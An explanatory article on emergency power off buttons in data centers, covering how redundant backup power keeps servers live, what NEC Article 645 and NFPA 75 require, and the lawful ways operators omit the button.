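# Emergency Power Off Systems in Data Centers: Fire-Code Requirements, Operation and Use as a Deliberate Shutdown

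## How a data center is powered and why one switch does not turn it off

An emergency power off (EPO) system lets one person cut the power to the computers in a room, and usually to the cooling as well, by pressing a button near the exit. Data centers, the buildings that house large numbers of servers and the machinery to power and cool them, are the best-known place to find one, although TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* also lists manufacturing plants and telecommunications facilities. The button exists because switching off a data center's electricity in the ordinary way does not shut down the servers. Engineers design these sites to keep servers running when a power supply fails, so the servers also keep running when a firefighter opens the main breaker.

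### The path from the grid to the rack

Power reaches a large site over the utility's high-voltage lines and enters a substation, where transformers lower it to a medium voltage, usually somewhere between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear, a line-up of heavy breakers and switches, then divides it among separate feeders. Challa, Zhou and Jhala (2026), in *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers*, describe the rest of the chain as a block that a builder repeats until the site is big enough. They work at Argonne National Laboratory and wrote their design for grid planners, so it is a simplified site and not a real one, but the parts are the usual ones. Each block, which they call a power pod, has a transformer that lowers the voltage again and a switchboard that distributes the result. After that come four kinds of equipment that matter for the rest of the story:

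- A standby generator, normally a diesel engine, makes electricity on site when the utility cannot supply it.
- An automatic transfer switch connects the load to the utility in normal times and moves it to the generator when the utility supply fails.
- An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is a set of power electronics and batteries that keeps the load running when the incoming supply fails.
- A power distribution unit (PDU) is a cabinet that splits the power from the UPS into circuits for the racks, the tall metal frames that hold the servers.

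A pod in the Argonne design has one generator, one transfer switch, four UPS modules, each with a battery cabinet, and twelve PDUs. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in data centers, notes that further converters inside the rack lower the voltage to about one volt at the processor.

Most of the difficulty of turning off a data center comes from the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In the common "online" type, the batteries are already in the circuit, so nobody has to connect them when the grid fails. Massey (2005) described this arrangement in a firefighters' magazine article, *Changing high-rise fireground tactics (Part 1)*. A rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, the batteries sit in parallel on the direct-current side, and an inverter turns the direct current back into alternating current for the computers. The servers therefore run on the inverter's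 output whether the energy comes from the grid or from the batteries.

Designers duplicate much of this chain. Many servers have two power cords, and in a fully duplicated hall one cord goes to an "A" feed and the other to a "B" feed, each with its own UPS and PDUs. Engineers call this 2N, where N is the equipment needed to carry the load. The cheaper alternative, N+1, adds a single spare unit. Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun (2026) report in *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* that one widely used grade of data center generally has N+1 for the grid supply and generators and 2N for the UPS and distribution. With 2N, technicians can shut down an entire UPS path for maintenance while the servers run on the other.

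### What happens when someone opens the main breaker

Suppose smoke is coming from a server room and the fire crew opens the main breaker, as it would in an ordinary office building. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* gives typical timings for what happens next.

1. The UPS loses its input. The batteries carry the load from that instant, and the servers run on without a gap.
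2. The automatic transfer switch detects the dead supply and signals the generator to start. The generator needs perhaps 5 to 10 seconds to reach a stable output.
3. The transfer switch moves the load to the generator, which takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. The batteries cover this interval too.
4. The generator now carries the computers and their cooling for as long as the fuel lasts. One tank commonly holds about a day's supply, and large sites keep two or three days' worth.

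Within about ten seconds of the crew cutting the utility power, backup generators are running outside and the cables in the smoky room are as live as they were before.

Opening a breaker between the transfer switch and the UPS does not shut down the data center either. The generator can no longer feed that UPS, but the batteries can still hold the load for about 5 to 15 minutes, and the B feed is unaffected. Stopping a generator may also fail. *Response Considerations for Data Centers*, by Neal, Gregg and Collins, draws on experience in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has several large data center complexes. It warns that stopping one generator may bring in the batteries and the remaining generators, and describes sites with eight generators that need only two or three to power everything.

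A big site has no obvious main breaker. The Argonne design for 100 megawatts of computing has 40 low-voltage switchboards, each with its own generator.

The same sequence has occurred on a much larger scale. On the morning of July 22, 2026, a single transmission line in Northern Virginia faulted, and about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had seen. PJM identified the loads as data centers and described two waves, the first of 2,970 megawatts and the second of 1,099, which followed when the sudden drop in demand disturbed the grid's voltage. (Together the waves slightly exceed Wharton's round figure.) According to Wharton, the likely cause was the way the data centers' equipment responds to a dip in voltage. Nobody at the utility had switched them off.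 NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, likewise described an earlier loss of about 1,500 megawatts as "customer-initiated" in its *Incident Review Large Load Loss*. Cutting grid power is therefore not a way to stop data centers, because they switch to backup power on their own and keep running.

Redundant power is a serious problem for fire crews because it takes longer to shut off. Massey estimated that cutting all power to an office tenant with a redundant supply can easily take 30 to 45 minutes, even in ideal conditions. At a telephone exchange in Hinsdale, Illinois, in 1988, it took more than two hours and several attempts because the building had redundant sources and no simple way to shut them off in an emergency. During that time, firefighters worked beside arcing equipment.

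Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*, written under the 2005 edition of the US electrical code, justifies having an EPO on the grounds that opening the main breaker leaves the UPS powering the equipment. Firefighters have no time to study an unfamiliar building's wiring diagrams, so they need one quick control that cuts power from both the incoming supply and the UPS. *S 1.26 Emergency circuit-breakers*, an older safeguard from Germany's federal information security agency, requires the installer to make sure that the switch turns off the UPS and does not merely disconnect it from the outside supply.

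### The button by the door

*Emergency Power Off*, a notice for the computer science department's server room at the University of California San Diego, describes one button at each exit door, under a cover that prevents accidental shutdowns. Any one of the buttons cuts power to every piece of equipment and every circuit in the room. The notice lists fire, smoke and water flowing into the room as reasons to press it. People should first look for staff in the hallway, but if they find none they should not hesitate, since personal safety comes before the machines. Restoring power is deliberately harder, because staff must come and confirm that the danger has passed, and the reset needs a key.

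Commercial sites look similar. Neal and colleagues describe a kiosk just inside the server room entrance that holds the fire alarm panel and sometimes an EPO button behind a hinged clear cover. One building manager warned them that pressing the button could cost millions of dollars, and they advise considering it only when there is an immediate threat to life.

The emergency switch is placed near the door so that staff can reach it in a fire. The German safeguard gives the example of a government agency whose server room had no such switch. Staff could cut the power from the main panel in the basement or from the room's own panel, which was on the wall opposite the entrance. Someone would have had to cross the burning room to reach that panel.

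### From rack to campus

"Turning off the data center" can refer to very different amounts of equipment, and people often shift between these amounts when making claims about EPO buttons.

The smallest unit is the **rack**. *EasyRider* puts the peak draw of a conventional rack at around 30 kilowatts and that of the densest newer racks at over 100. Some large machines have their own emergency switch. IBM's *Unit emergency power off* describes one on the front of a server's first frame that confines utility power to the machine's power compartment. An installer can connect this switch to the room's EPO system, but the two are separate controls.

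A **zone** is whatever one EPO control shuts down, either part of a room or all of it. The **room** is the space that holds the computers. The electrical code calls it an information technology equipment room, and operators of large sites call it a data hall. Halls vary widely in size. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's guide to power components gives 2 megawatts of computing and 1 megawatt of cooling as a usual block for a single hall. In the Argonne example, each hall has six 2.5-megawatt pods, for a total of 15 megawatts, or about 500 racks at 30 kilowatts each.

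A **building** may contain one hall or many. Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024) reports that a small data center might need 18 megawatts. A **campus** is a group of buildings with a shared connection to the grid. WHRO (2024), a Virginia public broadcaster, reported that one campus can use more power than a large reactor at the state's North Anna nuclear plant produces. The Argonne design for a campus with 500 megawatts of computing has 34 data halls, 200 generators, 800 UPS modules and 2,400 PDUs.

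The button at the exit controls only its own room or zone. If a button on that campus controls a whole hall, pressing it shuts down that hall and leaves 33 others running.

### Model codes and the officials who apply them

Local law determines whether a room needs an emergency power off button. In many countries a ministry writes the national building rules, but in the US private organizations write model codes, which are complete sets of rules drafted for governments to adopt. The Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025) explains that a model code becomes law only when a state, city or other jurisdiction enacts it, in whole or in part and with any changes it chooses.

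The most important codes on this subject come from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit founded in 1896 that publishes more than 300 codes and standards. The two relevant ones are the National Electrical Code (NEC), also known as NFPA 70, which covers electrical installations of every kind, and NFPA 75, which covers protecting computer equipment from fire. TechTarget traces NFPA 75 to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon that did more than $6 million of damage, after which the NFPA issued its first standard for electronic computer systems.

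The *National Electrical Code* (NEC) is "enforced in all 50 states", according to NFPA's page on the code. NFPA 75 is legally binding only where a jurisdiction has adopted it, and even there its terms may be negotiable, according to TechTarget.

The version of the NEC in force also varies across the 50 states, because the NFPA revises the code every three years and states adopt new editions at their own speed. In *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*, Morris (2026) counted 19 states on some form of the 2023 edition and six already on the 2026 edition. Wisconsin had only just moved on from the 2017 edition. Local governments make changes too. For instance, Chicago's *14E-1-100 Definitions* adopts the NEC's definitions by reference but rewrites some of them. Since some building codes cover only new construction, an older hall may lawfully keep an arrangement that an inspector would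 reject in a new one.

The authority having jurisdiction, or AHJ, decides how these rules apply to a particular room. EC&M's *Who's Got the Power?* (2015) quotes the definition in the 2014 NEC, which covers any organization, office or individual responsible for enforcing a code or standard or for approving an installation. In Chicago the AHJ is the commissioner of buildings. Elsewhere it may be a building department or a fire marshal, and one project can have several AHJs. Usually, a builder applies for a permit, the department reviews the plans, and inspectors visit during or after construction.

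The authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) interprets the code's requirements as well as enforcing them, and can grant special permission where the code provides for it (Johnston, 2023, *Enforcement and Approvals*). Two identical server rooms in neighboring counties can therefore end up with different emergency power off buttons, so EC&M advises project teams to find out who their AHJ is, preferably by name, at the start of a project.

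## What the electrical code and the fire standard require

### The Pentagon fire and the purpose of the rule

The 1959 Pentagon fire led to NFPA 75. The first edition appeared in 1962, according to *NFPA 75-2024* (2024), an analysis of the current edition by the product-testing company UL Solutions. New editions have typically followed about every four years.

Engineers give two reasons for requiring a way to cut the power. One is that it limits damage to the computers. The other, which Consulting-Specifying Engineer gave in its defense of the EPO, is that firefighters need a quick way to make a room safe when they don't know its wiring. A button can do both, but the reasons lead to different rules. An owner might reasonably accept the risk of going without a button if it only protects the owner's property, but the owner's willingness to lose some servers is irrelevant if the button protects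 the fire crew.

The stated purpose of NFPA 75 is to protect IT equipment and the areas around it "from damage by fire or its associated effects", which the standard lists as smoke, corrosion, heat and water. The previous edition used the same sentence (NFPA, 2020). A designer may depart from the standard's detailed rules by showing that another design performs as well. In the revisions that NFPA (2023) prepared for the current edition, the test for such a design is whether the equipment escapes damage, and that test does not mention people.

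The standard's explanatory notes also advise operators to have the power off before sprinkler water reaches the fire, to limit damage to the computers. Where sprinklers could open before anyone notices the fire, the notes recommend a detection system that cuts the power automatically. This helps protect the servers from water damage but does much less for firefighters, who would not yet have left the station.

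The clauses on shutdown controls require that emergency responders, as well as staff, be able to reach them. An operator who wants to do without the controls must keep qualified people available around the clock to advise the fire crew. These requirements are harder to explain as protection for the machines alone, since access for the operator's own staff would have been enough for that. The NEC contains a nearly identical rule, and it also aims to protect people as well as property from electrical hazards.

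So the standard exists mainly to protect equipment, while the part about remote shutdown makes most sense as a provision for firefighters. Some people in the field think the NFPA should settle the matter. Among the proposals for the next edition that NFPA (2026) collected from the public is one from Kelly Nicolello of UL Solutions, who argues that the standard's title may mislead "unless the goal is to just protect the ITE itself". (ITE is the NFPA's abbreviation for information technology equipment.)

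### Article 645 is a bargain over wiring

The NEC has no general requirement that computer rooms have an EPO. Its EPO requirement is in Article 645, which covers IT equipment rooms and is optional. NFPA 75's explanatory notes state that even for a data center that meets all the article's conditions, "it is permissible to opt out of Article 645".

The space under the floor helps explain why anyone would opt in. Many computer rooms have a raised floor, a platform of removable panels with space beneath it for cables. In some rooms, this space also carries cold air to the racks. A fire there is especially hazardous because burning cable gives off smoke and the cooling fans blow it straight into the room.

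The NEC's ordinary wiring rules, in Chapter 3, are therefore strict about spaces that carry air. Power wiring there generally has to run in metal conduit or in metal-clad cable without a plastic jacket, and electricians can't hide flexible cords under a floor. Data cable needs a "plenum" rating, which means a laboratory has tested it for low smoke and slow flame spread. These rules are inconvenient in a computer room, where staff add and move racks and want to plug them in anywhere.

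Article 645 relaxes these rules by permitting flexible power cords and some plastic-jacketed conduit under a raised floor. NFPA 75 allows power cords of up to 15 feet in the air space and exempts cables that connect one machine to another from that limit. If the space has automatic fire suppression, cheaper general-purpose data cables can lie exposed to the airflow. Without suppression, only plenum cable can be exposed, and the cheaper kinds must run in metal raceways.

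In exchange, the builder must meet six conditions. In the 2023 NEC they are in section 645.4:

1. The room has disconnecting means that comply with section 645.10.
2. The room has its own cooling and ventilation system. If it shares one with other parts of the building, fire and smoke dampers must be able to seal the ducts where they enter the room.
3. A recognized testing laboratory has certified ("listed") the IT and communications equipment in the room.
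4. Only people who maintain or operate the equipment occupy the room or have access to it.
5. Fire-rated walls, floors and ceilings separate the room from other occupancies.
6. The room contains no electrical equipment or wiring unrelated to its operation.

A room must meet every condition to use the relaxed rules. Those rules allow more combustible material in a stream of moving air, so the builder must enclose the room, keep unrelated people and wiring out of it, and give someone a way to stop the electricity and the fans. For example, if a room has an EPO button but ordinary office walls, the builder cannot use the relaxed rules to run cords under the floor.

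NFPA 75's notes set this out as a procedure. The designer first checks whether the data center is "modular" (roughly, delivered as a prefabricated unit), because a different article covers modular data centers. If it isn't, the designer checks whether the project consists of IT equipment in an IT equipment room, as the NEC defines them, and then whether it meets the six conditions. The designer must follow the ordinary rules for power, data and fiber-optic wiring if the project doesn't meet the conditions, and may choose to follow them even if it does.

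A project that opts out must still follow the rest of the code, including Chapters 1, 2 and 4, which cover general requirements, circuit protection and equipment. The room will still have circuit breakers and local disconnects, so an electrician with enough time and good drawings can turn everything off. The NEC does not require such a project to have a single remote control that does this.

### What section 645.10(A) requires

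Section 645.10 requires an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room "or in designated zones within the room". In NFPA documents, "approved" means acceptable to the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ). There are two ways to comply. Part (A), the usual one, describes remote disconnect controls, commonly called EPO buttons. Part (B) exempts certain critical systems from having them.

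An operator with ten IT equipment rooms, all wired under Article 645, needs disconnecting means for each room but does not need a master control over all ten. People often incorrectly describe the rule as requiring a switch for the whole building.

The operator also needs a similar way to disconnect the ventilation and cooling systems dedicated to the room or zone, because fans feed air to a fire and spread its smoke. The requirement covers only dedicated systems, so the button does not have to shut down the building's main air conditioning, even if that system also serves the room.

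**Dampers.** Shared ducts could still carry smoke to those offices, so disconnecting the ventilation must also close any fire and smoke dampers the room is required to have. These are sets of metal plates that shut off a duct. Closing them helps to contain the smoke and keeps fresh air out.

Emergency power off controls must be in approved locations that authorized staff and emergency responders can readily reach in a fire. Editions up to 2008 specified the principal exit doors. The newer wording leaves the choice to the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ), which may well still prefer the door. A button at the exit is therefore common practice and often a local requirement, but the current national text also allows a fire command room or a guarded entrance if the AHJ approves it.

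The controls for equipment power and for cooling must be grouped together and labeled. A single control for both is allowed, and is simpler to use in smoke. Linking them also prevents someone from shutting off only the cooling, which would make the running servers overheat and could give the crew a second problem during the emergency.

**Zones.** An operator can divide a room into zones so that each control shuts down only part of it, but every zone needs an approved means of confining fire and smoke inside it. Zoning can limit the effect of a mistaken press in a very large hall. The 15-megawatt hall in the Argonne design has six power pods. With one zone for each pod, a mistaken press would stop 2.5 megawatts of computing, or about 83 racks at 30 kilowatts each, instead of all 500. Separate buttons and circuits are not enough if smoke can spread freely between pods. Operators who want small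 zones may have to build walls, or an alternative the AHJ will accept, and walls obstruct airflow and make equipment harder to move.

**Guards.** Finally, the operator may add protection against unintentional operation, such as a hinged cover. The section permits this and does not require it.

Section 645.10(A) does not specify how fast the power must go off, what the control should look like or how often to test it. Most of the missing detail comes from the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ), the manufacturer or the engineer, which is one reason installations differ so much.

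### The 2026 edition keeps the bargain

The NFPA reorganized the NEC extensively for 2026 and renumbered parts of Article 645. Stanley Kaufman of CableSafe, a cable consultancy, described the changes in a proposal to update NFPA 75's notes, which appears in NFPA's collection. The six conditions move from section 645.4 to section 645.5, and the definitions of IT equipment and the IT equipment room move to Article 100, which now holds the code's definitions. According to Kaufman, the article still has six conditions and is still optional for data centers.

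The rules for projects that opt out of Article 645 have changed more. The requirements for their data and fiber wiring are now in Articles 720, 722 and 725, instead of 725 and 770. In *NEC 2026 changes for data/communication wiring*, Donelan (2025) told a mailing list of network operators that data and communications wiring inside buildings had moved into Chapter 7, which makes it subject to the code's general requirements. Donelan said that many practices designers had treated as optional would become mandatory, and expected the biggest change to be the clear working space required around equipment. If that is right, opting out of Article 645 may take a little more effort than it used to, though Donelan was describing the new code in general and did not discuss the EPO.

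This affects few projects so far. By Morris's count, six states use the 2026 edition, so most American inspectors will be citing section 645.4 for some time.

### Modular data centers get no choice

A modular data center is a prefabricated enclosure that holds several racks of IT equipment along with their power and cooling. It may look like a shipping container. An enclosure that holds only support equipment, such as a container of switchgear placed beside an ordinary data hall, does not count as one unless it belongs to a particular modular data center.

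Modular data centers are covered by Article 646 of the code, which the NFPA added in 2014. As first adopted, the article required an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the unit in accordance with section 645.10, and a similar means of disconnecting the dedicated cooling, which also had to close the dampers. This requirement applies whether or not the builder wants to run cords under a floor, and NFPA 75's notes mention the right to opt out only for data centers that are not modular.

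Both articles lead to 645.10, but an ordinary room has to comply with it only in exchange for a concession, while a modular unit has to comply without receiving one. The reference to 645.10 seems to include both of its branches, so a modular unit that qualified as a critical system could presumably use the exemption in part (B). The modular article lets a unit that a laboratory has already certified as a modular data center meet a shorter list of rules on site, so the buyer of such a unit should check what the certification says about shutdown.

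### NFPA 75 asks for nearly the same thing

NFPA 75 has its own version of the rule in section 11.4.5, and much of the wording matches the NEC. The clauses in the 2024 edition are as follows.

| Clause | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 11.4.5.1 | An approved means of disconnecting all electronic equipment in the room or in designated zones |
| 11.4.5.2 | A similar means for all dedicated cooling and ventilation |
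| 11.4.5.3 | Disconnecting the ventilation must close all required fire and smoke dampers |
| 11.4.5.4 | The operator must use remote controls or the alternative in 11.4.5.4.2 |
| 11.4.5.4.1.1 | Remote controls must be in approved places that staff and responders can readily reach in a fire |
| 11.4.5.4.1.2 | Controls for equipment and ventilation must be grouped and identified |
| 11.4.5.4.1.3 | One control may serve both |
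| 11.4.5.4.1.4 | Each zone must have an approved means of confining fire and smoke |
| 11.4.5.4.1.5 | The operator may add protection against unintentional operation |
| 11.4.5.4.2 | An operator who meets five criteria needs no remote controls |
| 11.4.5.5 | Installations that qualify under Article 685 of the NEC, which covers systems that need an orderly shutdown, are acceptable |

The word "approved" appears six times in these clauses, so the AHJ has as much influence here as under the NEC. Neither "button" nor "emergency power off" appears, so an operator could propose a key switch or a labeled handle and would need only the AHJ's approval.

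NFPA 75 protects IT equipment areas, which NFPA (2018) defined to include support rooms that share the IT equipment room's special air conditioning. But the duty to disconnect electronic equipment in Section 11.4.5 covers only the IT equipment room itself or zones within it. Like the NEC, the section has no rule for the whole building.

Two clauses contain overlapping rules about dampers. Clause 11.4.5.3 requires them to close when someone disconnects the ventilation, and clause 11.1.3 requires them to operate when someone uses the disconnecting means or when a smoke detector goes off. Nicolello has proposed deleting 11.4.5.3 as redundant. The deletion should not change what happens in a fire, because 11.1.3 would remain.

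Two differences from the NEC are more important. The NEC limits its exemption from remote controls to critical operations data systems, while NFPA 75's exemption is open to any operator who meets the criteria. The second difference is more fundamental. Once NFPA 75 applies to a room, section 11.4.5 requires the operator to provide disconnecting means whatever kind of wiring lies under the floor, even if choosing metal conduit exempts the project from section 645.10 of the NEC.

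### The risk assessment decides whether NFPA 75 applies

Insurers also use NFPA 75 to approve computer rooms, as UL Solutions notes, so an operator may have to follow the standard under an insurance policy even where no law requires it.

Under clause 1.3.1 of the fire standard, the decision to apply the standard must rest on a documented risk assessment, which is unusual for a fire standard. The assessors consider the safety of occupants, responders and the public, the cost of losing equipment or records, the need for continuous service, the strength of the local fire department and whether a backup site exists. The result would be very different for a server room that handles a hospital's records than for one that a company uses to test software.

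In principle this is a sensible way to avoid requiring expensive protection in unimportant rooms, but Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire protection contractor, doubts that it happens. Kaiser told the NFPA that risk assessments are often badly done, and reported never having worked on a data center project where anyone had discussed one. This is one contractor's experience, and the owner and engineers might discuss the assessment without the contractor present. Still, if Kaiser is roughly right, many operators are applying or ignoring section 11.4.5 without the risk assessment on which that decision is supposed to be based.

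Kaiser wants to replace the assessment with thresholds. Under the proposal in NFPA's collection, the standard would apply to any IT equipment rooms and areas that meet at least one of three tests:

- a combined area of more than 1,000 square feet
- total IT power consumption of 500 kilowatts or more
- a single rack that consumes 30 kilowatts or more

Most modern data centers would easily meet these thresholds. Seventeen racks at 30 kilowatts each would meet the power threshold, and a typical 2-megawatt hall draws four times as much as it requires. *EasyRider* puts the peak draw of a conventional rack at about 30 kilowatts, so practically any hall for training AI models would qualify with its first rack. A server closet with three modest racks would fall outside the standard even if a hospital depended on it, whereas the present approach can, at least in principle, take the hospital into account.

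At present, the risk assessment determines whether the standard applies. Kaiser's companion proposals would make the detailed rules apply by default, and an operator who wanted to depart from them would need an approved assessment to justify it. For the EPO, section 11.4.5 would then be the default in every data center above the thresholds, provided that the jurisdiction had adopted the standard. Kaiser's trade would presumably gain from wider use of a fire protection standard, but the NFPA could easily check the complaint about missing paperwork with owners and inspectors.

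Joshua Griffith of the US Army Corps of Engineers, writing for an NFPA advisory committee, proposed that the assessment also cover the cybersecurity of fire protection and power management systems, because an attacker who controlled them might cause a fire or make one worse. Nicolello warned that "industry is moving faster than the codes" and asked the committee to form a working group on modern data centers.

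None of these changes is in force. They are proposed for the 2028 edition of NFPA 75, and the 2024 edition remains the most recent. HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* listed a committee meeting on the first draft for April 28, 2026. An earlier notice in the magazine listed meetings on April 7 and 8. The public can comment on the first draft before the committee prepares a second.

### One room, wired two ways

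In a hypothetical example, a company is fitting out a 1,200-square-foot room with 20 racks that draw 10 kilowatts each. Cold air reaches the racks through a raised floor, and a UPS backs them up. The county enforces the 2023 NEC and has not adopted NFPA 75.

In the first design, the electrician wants to plug the racks into outlets under the floor with flexible cords and run general-purpose data cable through the same space. Only Article 645 allows this. The company therefore builds fire-rated walls, restricts access, buys certified equipment and meets the rest of the six conditions, including section 645.10. That section requires a remote control that cuts the power and cooling, unless the company qualifies for the exemption in part (B).

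In the second design, the electrician runs the power overhead in metal conduit and uses plenum-rated cable for any data wiring that stays below the floor. This complies with the ordinary rules, so the company does not need Article 645 and the NEC does not require an EPO.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Power to the racks | Flexible cords under the floor | Metal conduit overhead |
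| Data cable under the floor | General-purpose, with fire suppression in the space | Plenum-rated |
| Wiring rules | Article 645 | Chapter 3 and the ordinary data wiring rules |
| Must it meet the six conditions? | Yes | No |
| Does the NEC require an EPO? | Yes, unless exempt | No |
| If NFPA 75 applied | Remote controls or the alternative | Remote controls or the alternative |

The result looks odd to a firefighter because the NEC's EPO rule depends on the wiring method, while the hazard that fire crews complain about comes mostly from backup power. The two rooms contain the same racks and UPS, and either would still be live after a crew opened the main breaker. The second room has less fuel under its floor, which is a real improvement, but its batteries are just as dangerous to someone holding a hose.

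If the county adopted NFPA 75 or the company's insurer insisted on it, and the risk assessment brought the room within its scope, section 11.4.5 would apply equally to both designs. Both would also meet Kaiser's thresholds, because the room is larger than 1,000 square feet. Even without NFPA 75, the county could amend its electrical code to require a button in every computer room. A designer who has avoided Article 645 should therefore ask the AHJ about local amendments before leaving the button off the drawings.

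### Outside the United States

Other countries do not share the Article 645 arrangement. Many base their wiring rules on IEC 60364, an international standard that requires emergency switching where someone may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger. The designer must judge whether a computer room is such a place. An older German federal safeguard for information security recommended an emergency switch for server rooms. Britain has a separate code of practice for fire protection of electronic equipment, BS 6266, which NFPA 75 lists among its references. TIA-942, sometimes cited as an international rule, is a voluntary design standard from an American trade body, the Telecommunications Industry Association. It covers EPO arrangements, and operators in many countries use it to design and certify data centers, but it is binding only if a contract or regulator requires it. An operator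 building the same hall in Virginia, Frankfurt and London would therefore have to decide separately for each site whether to install an EPO button.

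## How operators lawfully do without the button

Many operators prefer not to have an EPO button, because one mistaken press can cut power to a room designed never to lose it. US rules allow four ways to omit it. An operator can avoid Article 645 of the NEC, claim that article's exemption for critical systems, use a broader alternative in NFPA 75, or qualify under an article meant mainly for industrial plants.

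### Wiring the room to the ordinary rules

The NEC requires an EPO only in rooms that use Article 645's relaxed wiring rules, so the simplest way to avoid the button is to wire the room under the ordinary rules. The designer doesn't have to apply for an exemption or prove that the computers are important. The building department reviews the plans and inspects the work as for any other project.

The ordinary rules are a nuisance when cables run under a raised floor where cold air flows. Matthew Danowski, an electrical engineer, explains in EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018) that electricians have to secure and support the cables there, in addition to following the limits on materials. Consulting-Specifying Engineer calls this a "huge issue" because staff replace and move servers throughout a data center's life, and fixed cables make every move harder. Pilosov (2007), in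 *EPO/NEC*, a message to a mailing list of network operators, mentions a smaller loss, which is Article 645's permission for a PDU to hold several panels of breakers in one cabinet.

Operators who run their cables above the racks lose little by opting out of Article 645 and giving up these concessions. The article has no requirements for overhead cable, according to Steve McCluer of Schneider Electric and Stanley Kaufman in EC&M's *The 2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*. The trade magazine Mission Critical concluded that data centers with overhead cabling, or without raised floors, probably don't need Article 645.

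Many people in the industry didn't know they had this choice. Before 2011, Article 645 stated that it "shall apply" if a room met certain conditions. According to McCluer and Kaufman, readers took "shall" to mean that any room full of computers had to meet those conditions. The 2011 edition replaced the phrase with "shall be permitted". Gary Jones, an instructor with the International Association of Electrical Inspectors, had wanted inspectors to be reminded that computers alone don't bring a room under the article.

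In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, on an online forum for building code professionals, an official writing as jar546 admitted to wrongly enforcing the EPO requirement "for years". Designers sometimes argued, but none pointed out that their wiring already met the ordinary rules. "I was wrong, but so were they", the official wrote, because the designers didn't know that Article 645 existed. One pseudonymous official's recollection can't show how common the mistake was, but it suggests that some rooms have buttons only because neither the inspector nor the designer checked whether the rule applied. The official now advises inspectors to ask whether a project uses the relaxed wiring rules before they enforce section 645.10.

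Opting out doesn't satisfy NFPA 75 where that standard applies, isn't available for prefabricated modular data centers, and can be overridden by local law. McMenamin, McCluer and Crim report in *Good Intentions Poorly Executed* that more than one US jurisdiction has amended the NEC to require a key switch on the outside of the building that cuts all power, including the batteries. In the message that Pilosov was answering, Leo Bicknell passed on a similar account from a data center builder. Cities typically wanted one EPO for the whole structure, but the builder had lawfully built without one in several more rural places. The account is secondhand and dates from 2007, but local requirements like these may help explain why so many people believe that the national code requires a building-wide switch.

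Mike Holt, who trains electricians and publishes guides to the NEC, thinks most owners should accept the button. In EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012), he argues that the benefits of Article 645 generally outweigh its drawbacks, and that owners who decide against it nearly always do so because they dislike the button. Locks and clear signs make accidental shutdowns much less likely, and a room that needs a fire crew is about to lose its service anyway. The last point is convincing for a serious fire but weaker for a small one in a single rack, where staff might isolate the rack and keep the rest of the hall running.

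### The campaign to change the code

Opting out didn't help operators who wanted to keep their cords under the floor. In 2007, leaders from AFCOM, a professional association for data center managers, and the Uptime Institute, which advises on data center reliability, began working together to change the rule. Some very large companies had already pressured the NFPA without success, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010).

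The campaigners found contacts inside the NFPA, traveled around the country to meet members of the panels that write the code, and looked into why the requirement existed. Richard Schlosser, the president of a data center design firm in Baltimore, spent a week in a Massachusetts library reading old codes and traced the requirement to the Pentagon fire.

The fire service was reluctant to give up a control that it regarded as a way to save lives. The campaigners therefore offered two substitutes:

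- The operator could keep a trained supervisor on duty 24 hours a day. The supervisor would meet the fire crew and follow an approved procedure before anyone entered with hoses.
- The operator could keep the button but move it from the exit to a locked room that firefighters could enter and the public could not.

The 2011 NEC included both ideas, with the freer choice of location in section 645.10(A) and the reliance on staff and a procedure in section 645.10(B). The proposal cleared its last opportunity for objections at the NFPA's June 2010 meeting.

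TechTarget expected local jurisdictions to take one to three years to adopt the new edition, so most operators would have to wait until 2013 or 2014 for the change to reach them. Tom Roberts, an AFCOM board member who managed data centers for a healthcare company, advised others to get to know their AHJ and ask for early adoption. Before the national code changed, Roberts had persuaded a local fire marshal to let the company keep its EPO in bypass, although the bypass didn't work because of a mistake in the building plans.

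### The exemption for critical systems

Section 645.10(B) covers a "critical operations data system". The NEC defines this as an IT system that has to run without interruption for any of four reasons: public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. An operator of such a system can omit the remote disconnect controls by meeting five conditions, which Danowski quotes from the code:

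1. The operator has an approved procedure for removing power and stopping air movement in the room or zone, and maintains it.
2. Qualified people are continuously available to advise emergency responders and instruct them in how to disconnect the power.
3. The room has a fire detection system that senses smoke.
4. The room has an approved fire suppression system that suits the equipment.
5. Cables under a raised floor meet stricter rules, which do not cover power cords or the branch circuits that feed the racks.

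Danowski advises operators to get the AHJ's approval for all of this, including the decision to call the system critical. McCluer and Kaufman expected an emergency management director or someone similar, rather than the electrical inspector, to make that decision with the AHJ's agreement. That seems sensible for a 911 center, but such a director is less obviously the right person to judge whether a bank can tolerate an interruption.

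The second condition is probably the most expensive for a small operator. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for vacations and sickness. A large data center normally has staff on site at all hours and may only need to train them. A company that leaves its server room unstaffed overnight would have to hire a team to meet the condition.

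The cable condition also removes part of the benefit of using Article 645. In the 2011 edition, it meant that signal cables exposed to the airflow under the floor had to be plenum-rated. The operator could still use flexible power cords there, but not the cheaper data cables that the article otherwise allows in a space with fire suppression.

### How far "business continuity" reaches

Public safety, emergency management and national security are fairly clear categories. "Business continuity" could cover almost any commercial data center, since companies that pay for backup generators usually do so to avoid interruptions.

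Danowski accepts that the definition "can be interpreted broadly" but recommends that designers and owners give particular weight to public safety and emergency management. Holt reads it far more narrowly and holds that section 645.10(B) applies only to installations under Article 708, which sets special rules for the power supplies of critical facilities.

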